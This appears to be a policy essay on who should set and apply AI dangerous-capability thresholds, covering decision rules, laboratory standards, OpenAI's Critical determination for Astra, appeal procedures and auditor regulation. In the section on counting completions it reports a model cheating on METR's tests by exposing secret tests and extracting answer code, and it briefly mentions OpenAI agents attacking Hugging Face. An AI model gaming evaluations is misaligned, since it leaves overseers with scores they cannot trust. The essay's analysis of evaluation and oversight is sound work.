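The four decisions require different kinds of knowledge and authority, but they look like one technical finding when a single company makes them all under one policy and announces them in one post, as often happens. For example, a statistician can calculate how often a rule will clear a dangerous model by mistake, but the calculation doesn't determine how many such mistakes the public should tolerate.

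### Where a threshold comes from

A threshold for a dangerous capability should start from a risk tolerance, the most harm someone is prepared to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an approach that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this approach, a company states its tolerance and models how harm could occur. It then picks measurable levels of risk and pairs each with a level of protection that keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

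Suppose the regulator in the example will accept at most ten extra serious break-ins a year. Security researchers estimate that criminals would use the model to attack 500 company networks a year, and that its success rate on real networks would be a tenth of its rate in the simulation. A model that completes 20% of its simulated runs would cause 500 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 10 break-ins a year, so the threshold is 20%.

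The threshold falls to 10% if either the researchers double their estimate of attempts to 1,000 or the regulator halves the number of break-ins it will accept to five. Other researchers can check the corrected estimate, but the regulator is deciding how much harm other people should bear.

Security researchers should make the estimates. A body that answers to those who would suffer the break-ins, such as a legislature or a regulator acting under its laws, should set the tolerance. A developer can accept risks to its own business, but most of the companies on those 500 networks have no contract with it and no way to refuse the risk.

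Developers rarely publish a risk tolerance that anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. The scores involve subjective judgement and cover only the published frameworks, so a company with a low score may have a careful internal policy, but outsiders can't compare its decisions with a policy they haven't seen.

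OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm. OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so readers might disagree sharply about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance each year is acceptable.

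### Three completions in ten runs

Now suppose the evaluator tests another model, which completes three of its ten runs. The estimated rate is 30%, but the true rate could be well above or below that. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible true rates for a count of successes. For an observed rate p in n runs, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

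With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The 20% threshold lies inside this interval, so whether the result counts as crossing it depends on the decision rule. The table applies three possible rules to this result and to several others.

| Completions | 95% interval | Crossed if the estimate is at least 20% | Crossed only if the lower bound is above 20% | Crossed unless the upper bound is below 20% |
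|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% | Not crossed | Not shown | Crossed |
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Crossed | Not shown | Crossed |
| 5 of 10 | 24–76% | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 0 of 16 | 0–19% | Not crossed | Not shown | Not crossed |
| 30 of 100 | 22–40% | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The lower-bound rule requires strong evidence of danger. With ten runs, a model has to complete at least five to be counted as crossing the threshold, and a model whose true rate is 40%, twice the threshold, would complete fewer than five in about 63% of tests. A developer would like this rule, especially if the developer could also keep the number of runs small.

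The upper-bound rule requires strong evidence of safety, which no model can provide in ten runs. Even a model that never gets into the network has an upper bound of about 28%, so the regulator would require safeguards for every model the evaluator tested. With no completions, the upper bound is z²/(n + z²), which first drops below 20% at 16 runs. A single completion raises the minimum to 25 runs. Even a fairly harmless model would often need more than 16 runs, since one with a true completion rate of 5% would get through 16 without a completion only 44% of the time.

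Under the upper-bound rule, setting the number of runs at ten decides the outcome in advance, because even ten clean runs are too few to pass. The body that chooses the decision rule should therefore set the number of runs at the same time. It should also name the formula for the interval, because the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval requires 17 clean runs instead of 16.

More runs make the choice of rule matter less. In a test of 100 runs, all three rules clear a model with 12 completions or fewer and count it as having crossed the threshold at 28 or more, so they disagree only between 13 and 27. But such a test costs ten times as much. The interval also covers only chance variation between runs, and more runs on one simulated network cannot show whether it resembles the networks that criminals attack.

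### What testing laboratories have to agree beforehand

Laboratories that test building materials or measuring instruments have the same problem. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that states whether an item meets a requirement to document its decision rule and take into account the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting the item. The laboratory must also name the rule in its report unless the requirement already includes one.

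*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, explains the main options. In simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit, as the estimate rule does in the table. An item measured exactly at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. To reduce this risk, a laboratory can add a guard band, a safety margin between the limit in the requirement and the limit it applies to measurements. If the margin equals the measurement's 95% uncertainty, the chance of wrongly accepting an item falls below 2.5%, assuming normally distributed errors. The upper-bound rule adds a similar margin to an AI test.

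A guard band can also protect the party under suspicion. As ILAC notes, anti-doping laboratories add a margin to the permitted level before they report a violation, and every laboratory uses the same margin. Police may want to be 99.9% certain that a driver broke the speed limit. These margins work like the lower-bound rule, since the authority would rather let some offenders go than punish an innocent person.

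A developer is more like a manufacturer whose product might hurt people than a driver facing a fine, because the regulator isn't punishing anybody. If the model is wrongly found to have crossed the threshold, the developer has to pay for some safeguards, whereas missing a real crossing may do much greater harm to strangers. But if the consequence were a ban on the model, a mistake would also be expensive for the developer and its customers, and the argument for the strict rule would be weaker.

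Once somebody has estimated the harm from each kind of mistake, the regulator can calculate when to require safeguards. If wrongly clearing a model does nine times as much damage as wrongly requiring safeguards, the regulator should require them whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait until the probability reaches 50%. A statistician can estimate the probability, given some assumptions about models in general, but setting the ratio requires a judgement about whose losses matter and how much.

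ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement because, in its reasoning, the customer who receives the statement bears the risk of a mistake. This works for a factory that sends in a pressure gauge and later relies on it. It would work badly in the example, where the evaluator's customer is the developer and other people would bear most of the losses from a false clearance. If the scheme's documents did not specify a rule, the developer and the evaluator could agree on the lower-bound rule between themselves and still follow the standard.

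The standard also provides the remedy, because it requires a laboratory to use any decision rule that the law prescribes. The parties don't need to agree on a rule that is already part of the requirement. So the regulator should write the rule alongside the 20% threshold, after hearing from developers and from the companies whose networks are at risk.

The regulator could also allow results between "crossed" and "not crossed". ILAC describes a scale of pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. On that scale, three completions in ten would be a conditional fail, because the result is above the limit but within the margin of uncertainty. The developer might then have to add temporary safeguards while the evaluator did more runs. The scale fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer, but it works only if the scheme limits how long a conditional result can last.

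### Counting the completions

All these rules treat the number of completions as settled, but in AI tests it can be disputed. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

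| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The scoring rule also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against its competitors. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier test. GPT-5.6 Sol scores below that if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed for 16 hours or more.

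Every way of handling cheating depends on an assumption about the model's ability. Evaluators who score it as failure assume that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Those who score it as success assume that it could have, or that the cheating itself was the skill of interest. Those who discard the attempts assume that the remaining tasks are representative, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

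METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, mainly because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. This judgement seems reasonable, but a decision rule applied to the time horizon could not have produced it.

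The same problem could decide the result in the invented scheme. If two of the three completions relied on the open password file, counting them gives a completion rate of 30%, scoring them as failures gives 10%, and discarding them gives 12.5% (one in eight). Which is right depends on the claim the test supports. The two runs shouldn't count if the claim is about skill at defeating a well-protected network, but perhaps they should if it is about break-ins at ordinary companies, where employees also leave passwords in open files.

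Scoring rules can affect whether a model meets a threshold, even when nobody cheats. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's method for testing whole conversations, in which a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Suppose a model does so in 2% of its replies, independently of what came before. It would fail about 33% of conversations with 20 replies but only 10% of those with five. If the threshold were 20% failed conversations, the result would depend on their length, so the protocol needs to specify it.

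Protocol owners should write these rules because they know how the test can go wrong. But a change in the scoring rule can move a model across the threshold even if neither the model nor the public's tolerance of risk has changed. The owner should therefore have to show the regulator how past results would have come out under the new rule.

### How OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical

When a threshold is a number, an accredited evaluator can determine whether a model has crossed it by applying the decision rule. But most thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities are descriptions, so whoever applies them has to interpret them. OpenAI does this itself for its own models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and determines whether a model has reached a threshold. The group recommends safeguards,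 OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A Critical capability creates a qualitatively new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

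In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. This resembles the upper-bound rule, since OpenAI acted before it had shown that the model was over the threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

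The formal determination followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

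These results are impressive, but they may not amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI's post describes one browser and one operating system in its expert-led tests, and a strict reader might have wanted more evidence before treating the threshold as crossed. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which requires less evidence, against its own short-term interest. I think it was right to, given what the model had done. Another company could read the same sentence strictly and release the same model with weaker safeguards.

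### What followed for Astra

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous weeks. It attributes a two-week pause in certain training to an earlier security incident. After the pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before the determination.

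OpenAI declared Astra Critical and announced in the same post that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and Axios reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

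By the time OpenAI formally found the model Critical, it already considered the safeguards adequate, and the determination didn't stop anything. The framework may have worked as intended, since it tells OpenAI to start on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt could produce the same sequence by delaying the determination until it was ready to release the model. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone which of these happened.

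A scheme can make such a delay useless by requiring a determination within, say, ten days of the test results and applying temporary safeguards from the day the results arrive. In the example, a developer whose model completed three of ten runs would then gain nothing from a long discussion about what the result meant.

Someone also has to set a second threshold for whether the safeguards work well enough. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other layers of protection should catch some of the remaining requests. However, the post doesn't give the lowest refusal rate OpenAI would have accepted, so readers can't tell how close the safeguards came to failing.

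OpenAI uses the rating "Critical" for models that need its strongest precautions, but the rating does not rule out release. In November it gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, and that 304 critical findings had been reported to Linux's maintainers. Restricted access may well be the best consequence for a model that is useful to both defenders and attackers, but OpenAI made that choice under its own policy, and it affects everyone who runs Linux.

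A developer that writes its own policy can change it when a model is close to a threshold. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way after Astra had neared the threshold. The September post kept the two conditions from 2025 almost word for word, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have moved this threshold for Astra. A publicly owned scheme would still do well to allow only changes that make a threshold stricter while a determination is pending.

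### What other developers and the EU leave open

OpenAI's framework names who decides, but in several others Stelling and colleagues could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and was the only company to describe in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

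Some companies also let the consequence of crossing a threshold depend on their competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions prevent a race to no safeguards, but they still allow OpenAI's safeguards to become only slightly stronger than those of a much less careful company.

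The law has begun to attach consequences to these thresholds, which companies still set themselves. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause would find it hard to break that promise.

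The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises its measures on accepting risk. Each signatory defines its own tiers of systemic risk and criteria for acceptable risk, then assesses its models against them. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, then add mitigations and repeat the risk assessment.

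The Code therefore fixes what happens when a threshold is crossed, but the developer sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. In the invented test, one signatory could set its limit at 20% and another at 50%. If both had a model that completed 30% of its runs, the first would have to hold its model back while the second could sell its own. The EU's AI Office receives the full frameworks and could notice the difference, and the Commission can run its own evaluations. But a signatory doesn't break the Code merely by choosing a higher limit than its competitor.

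### The case for developer-set thresholds

Developers see new capabilities first and can change their tests within days. A regulator that had tied its threshold to an ExploitBench score would have been relying on a test that Astra had already maxed out and whose answers the model might have seen. OpenAI replaced ExploitBench that same summer, but a public body that had to consult on every new test would probably have taken much longer.

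This is a good argument for letting specialists choose the tests and update the scores that correspond to a given level of risk, but it doesn't give developers the authority to decide what level is acceptable. In the earlier calculation, researchers could replace the test and revise the 20% figure every few months while the limit stayed at ten break-ins a year.

Developers can also point to their record. OpenAI declared its own model Critical and delayed parts of its release. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. No regulator had set these thresholds. A public threshold might discourage such caution if companies came to treat the legal minimum as enough.

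But voluntary caution can cause a developer to lose ground, and how long it lasts depends partly on what competitors do. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that when OpenAI called for common standards on 30 November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training and testing, and argued that such standards would let developers be careful without falling behind. The public's exposure also depends mostly on the least careful developer. If five companies require safeguards at 20% and a sixth waits until 60%, criminals will use the sixth company's model.

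Outside evaluators could make developers' determinations more credible without making those determinations themselves. In November, OpenAI began embedding assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Whether this helps depends on what the assessors can publish when they disagree with OpenAI. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

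### The case for public thresholds

The main argument for public thresholds is that the people at risk should have a say in how much risk they bear. Part of OpenAI's recent position supports this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they think society should decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a shared threshold.

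The proposal deals mainly with choosing a threshold. It leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play, so it names nobody outside the companies to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold or to impose consequences. A developer that disagreed with the others about whether its model had crossed it could carry on.

The proposed measure is also difficult for outsiders to use. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that the values OpenAI has published come from the company's internal code and that third parties can't verify them. For now, a regulator that adopted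 a perplexity threshold would have to rely on the developer to report whether a model had crossed it.

The best objection to public thresholds is that an authority can set a number without understanding it. It may lack the staff to judge the technical estimates, and companies will lobby it to set the number higher. If it gets the number wrong, the mistake affects every developer at once, whereas developers with different thresholds at least make different mistakes.

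A public authority can reduce these problems by deciding only how much harm is tolerable, how sure an evaluator must be before clearing a model, and what the developer has to do if the model isn't cleared. Specialists can then translate the tolerable harm into a score, publish their reasoning and revise the score as tests and models change. The evaluator can decide whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold, and a panel with no stake in the model can decide when the threshold is a description, with either decision open to appeal.

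The authority would still sometimes choose badly, so it should treat its threshold as a minimum standard. In the example, a developer that considered 20% too lax could add safeguards to its own models at 10%, but no developer could wait until 30%.

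## Complaints, appeals and reports of misconduct

Any determination can be wrong, and people besides the developer may notice. In the invented scheme, a second evaluator might find a fault in the simulated network, or an employee might see a manager delete a run. Criminals might use a model that passed the test to break into a company. The people who object in these cases know different things and want different remedies.

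| Objection | Who brings it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against a determination | The developer | The determination, and with it the duty to add safeguards |
| Technical challenge to a result or test item | Anyone who finds a fault, including another evaluator | The score, the test item and the scores of other models that faced the same item |
| Complaint about an evaluator's conduct | A developer, a rival or a customer | How the evaluator works, and perhaps its accreditation |
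| Report of misconduct | Staff of the evaluator or the developer | Whether an outside body investigates and imposes a penalty |
| Complaint by an affected outsider | A person or company that the model harmed | Whether anyone tests the model again or restricts it |

ISO/IEC's definition of a complaint covers every row in the table except the appeal. A scheme that merely copied the definition might send a whistleblower to the same inbox as a customer complaining about a late report. It might also correct too few scores. If the institute treated an open password file only as grounds for one developer's appeal, it would correct that developer's score and leave the same error in everyone else's.

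### What the ISO/IEC standards require

Three standards govern how the bodies in a scheme handle objections: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers of products and services, and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies. The procedure is much the same in each. A body that receives an objection checks whether it is responsible for the work in question. It acknowledges receipt, collects and verifies the facts, decides what to do and, where possible, formally notifies the sender of the outcome. People who took no part in the original work must make the decision or review and approve it.

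The employee who scored the ten runs in the example therefore couldn't rule on whether she had scored them correctly. A colleague could, although he has the same employer and the same interest in keeping the developer as a customer. A small evaluator may have nobody who understands the test but took no part in it. It would then have to bring in someone from outside, which ISO/IEC 17025 permits.

ISO/IEC 17025 provides for complaints but not appeals, because a laboratory normally reports a measurement and makes no decision about the product. ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17011 provide for both, but appeals under ISO/IEC 17011 come from evaluators that disagree with a decision about their own accreditation. If the invented evaluator is accredited only as a testing laboratory, these standards give the developer no right to appeal a determination about its model, so the scheme's own rules have to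 create that right.

A developer who is unhappy with the evaluator's answer can go to the accreditation body or the scheme owner. The accreditation body can examine whether the evaluator is still competent and impartial, and can suspend its accreditation, but it isn't responsible for rescoring the runs. The scheme owner can rule on what the protocol means and whether the network was faulty. The standards let each body set its own deadlines, so the scheme's rules must specify them if complaints need to be answered within weeks.

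### A dispute committee for network equipment

The GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, has a security scheme in which laboratories test equipment such as base stations, and operators read the reports before buying. Its *Network Security Assurance Scheme* (2023) sets out a more specific procedure, with a new three-member committee for each dispute.

The parties first have up to 20 calendar days to settle the matter. If they fail, each side names one committee member within five business days, and the two members must choose a third within ten business days of the decision to hold a hearing. No one directly involved or employed by a company affiliated with either side may serve. The committee decides by majority, normally within ten days, and its ruling binds the parties. The committee can revoke a product's evaluation or a laboratory's accreditation. If every stage takes its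 full time, the dispute lasts about six weeks.

An AI scheme could copy several of the details. The committee applies the rules in force when the dispute arose, though it may consider a later version if relevant. When a ruling exposes a fault in the rules, the committee refers the fault to the scheme's oversight board, which drafts a correction. Parties to a new dispute can avoid a hearing by choosing to follow a published ruling on a similar one.

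The procedure does not make clear whether it covers the kind of dispute the invented developer would bring. GSMA limits the committee to disagreements about what the scheme's rules mean and how to apply them. It leaves disputes over the facts and findings of an evaluation report to the laboratory and the equipment vendor. But its table of example disputes includes a vendor that disputes its evaluation results, so a vendor and a laboratory could each cite a passage in its favor.

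This ambiguity does limited damage in the GSMA scheme because each operator decides for itself whether the reported security is good enough. In the AI example, the disputed finding triggers a legal duty, so the committee needs clear authority to overturn it. GSMA's document also contains only rules, with no record of cases, so it is good evidence that an industry can agree on a dispute procedure with short deadlines but much weaker evidence that the procedure works when a large vendor loses.

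### Two disputed completions

For example, the model that completed three of its ten runs is above the 20% threshold. The developer says that the scoring software wrongly counted two of those runs as successes because the model connected to the database server, although it never opened the database. If the developer is right, the model completed one run in ten, or 10%.

Upholding the developer's objection may not change the outcome. Under a rule that compares the estimate with the threshold, the developer would no longer have to add safeguards. But the upper-bound rule requires evidence that the model is below 20%, and one completion in ten still leaves an upper bound of about 40%, so the developer would still have to add safeguards even if it won on every point. Whoever receives the appeal should first check whether the objection could change the determination, because if it can't, only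 the record needs correcting.

Suppose the scheme uses the estimate rule, so the appeal matters. The evaluator should be able to reopen the result to correct a clear mistake, such as a miscounted run, if it publishes the correction. But this dispute is partly about what the protocol means, since it might not specify whether connecting to the server counts as reaching the database. The institute owns the protocol, so it should answer that question, and its answer should apply to every model tested on the same edition.

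Neither of them should decide the appeal, since each would be judging its own work. A panel of three could decide it, with members chosen by GSMA's method except for one change. The regulator, rather than the evaluator, should name the counterpart to the developer's choice, because developers pay the evaluator and it may not want to oppose one.

The panel should rescore all ten runs, including the seven failures the developer hasn't mentioned, because a developer has an incentive to look only for failures that were scored as completions. Suppose a longer test has 100 runs, of which 20 are real completions, and the scoring software gets 10% of runs wrong in each direction. It misses two real completions and counts eight failures as completions, so the reported score is 26%. If the developer finds all eight false completions and nobody looks for the two missed ones, the corrected score is 18%,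 and the model is cleared by mistake. A full review gives 20%, which crosses the threshold. The reviewers also shouldn't know how the software scored each run.

A developer might prefer a new test to a review, which is reasonable if the network was broken during the original test. But if the new result replaces the old one, the developer gets another chance to pass by luck. If passing means completing no more than one of ten runs, a model with a true completion rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of passing. Its chance of passing at least once rises to 28% with one retest and 38% with two. If the original runs were sound, the evaluator should calculate one score from the old and new runs combined.

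Errors in the developer's favour have to be corrected by a different route, because no developer will appeal against a score that is too low. If the software recorded two real completions as failures, a rival might suspect the error but couldn't see the logs. The oversight body should be able to reopen a result on its own initiative, after a complaint or as part of a random check. It shouldn't impose safeguards merely because a rival has complained, since rivals would then have a reason to complain about every good result.

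### Safeguards and publication during an appeal

The extra safeguards should normally stay in force until the panel rules. Under the assumptions used earlier to derive the threshold, a model with a 30% completion rate would cause 15 serious break-ins a year, or nearly two during a six-week appeal. If the determination was correct, lifting the safeguards during the appeal would expose other companies to those break-ins, and the panel's ruling couldn't undo any theft of customer records. Keeping the safeguards would make the developer pay for six weeks of unnecessary protection if the determination was wrong, but it could then remove them.

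Obvious mistakes should be an exception. If the evaluator ran the wrong model, for example, the chair of the panel could lift the safeguards the same day. A scheme might also allow a lighter interim measure instead of a complete ban, since six weeks off the market could put a small developer out of business. But the developer should have to show that its appeal is likely to succeed and that the lighter measure would contain most of the risk.

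Readers of the result need to know about a pending appeal, so the scheme's public record should keep the score of 30%, mark the determination as under appeal, state the ground in a sentence and give the date by which the panel must rule. Deleting the score before the ruling would reward the developer for filing. After ruling, the panel should publish its decision and reasons, with the old and new scores side by side. The decision can describe the scoring error without revealing the layout of the network. Complaints about a named person's conduct should stay confidential until an investigation has found evidence to support them.

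### Whether appeals let developers delay

A developer with many lawyers could appeal against every unfavourable determination, and critics could reasonably object that this lets it sell a dangerous model for longer. This objection is strong when an appeal suspends the safeguards. If they stay in force, the developer gains nothing by prolonging the case and will probably want a quick ruling.

A developer could still cause delay by disputing the draft report for weeks before anyone made a determination, so temporary safeguards should start when the results arrive. It could also raise its grounds one at a time. The rules can require all grounds in a single filing within, say, ten working days, and accept a later one only if it rests on evidence the developer couldn't have had before.

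A high volume of appeals is harder to prevent. Even if a developer lost every appeal, answering its long technical objections could take up much of a small evaluator's time, and staff might learn to score doubtful runs as failures to avoid more appeals. A filing fee, refunded if the developer wins, would help, although it would hardly deter a large company. Publishing how often each developer appeals and how often it wins might deter frivolous appeals better.

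A slow panel would create the opposite problem, because a developer with a good case would keep paying for safeguards it didn't need. A fixed deadline protects the developer only if missing it has a consequence for the case. If the safeguards lapsed automatically, the developer would again have a reason to stall. The scheme could instead pay for an immediate new test by a different evaluator.

Abolishing internal appeals wouldn't remove the delay, because developers would take their disputes to court, where cases usually last longer than six weeks and the judge may never have seen an evaluation log. In EU proceedings, the law also gives developers a right to be heard. Internal appeals are quicker and can find errors in the tests, which occur even in those written by specialists, such as FrontierMath.

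### California's register of AI auditors

An appeal panel depends on the logs it receives. If a manager at the evaluator deleted an unfavourable run before anyone else saw it, only the staff may know, and they need someone other than that manager to report it to. California addressed part of this problem with AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026. The final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

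From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Under the law, an AI auditor is any individual or business that assesses AI for someone else. A covered audit assesses an AI system's internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary to comply with state law. The invented hacking test measures what a model can do, so it would probably fall outside this definition unless it were part of an audit of a developer's legally required controls.

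Auditors must tell the agency their contact details, which state laws they audit under, any accreditations they hold and what services they offer. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their protocols. They may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes the registration details with a statement that registration isn't an endorsement.

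By the same date, the agency must provide a way on its website to report misconduct by an auditor. Any natural person may use it, including the auditor's employees and the developer's staff. The agency keeps each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and shares reports with other state agencies as necessary for enforcement. Auditors must keep what they gave the developer, and the documents that support their results, for at least ten years. In the example, an investigator could then compare the reported score with the original logs long after the model had left the market.

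An auditor may not stop an employee from submitting a misconduct report or disclosing information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including through an employment contract. The auditor also may not retaliate against an employee who does so. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information indicates a breach of the law, even if that belief turns out to be mistaken.

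The agency may investigate a report but doesn't have to. The law sets no fine of its own, but a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. An auditor removed from the register can't sell covered audits in California. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal.

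Licensed accountants and accounting firms can satisfy the law's independence and reporting requirements by complying with their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back.

AB 1405 lets employees report misconduct to an agency outside their own firm and protects them from retaliation when they do. But the agency doesn't have to acknowledge the report, investigate it within a set time or tell the sender what happened. ISO/IEC expect a laboratory to do most of this for an ordinary complaint. The anti-retaliation rule binds only the auditor, so a developer's employee who reports an auditor's misconduct through the website has to look to other laws for protection against the developer.

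### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI showed that a developer's staff can risk their jobs when they deal with outside evaluators. On 1 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The three were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Their alleged violations included work involving an external evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

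Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denies sharing any company secrets. Wang says the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove.

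OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described. It also told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

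According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

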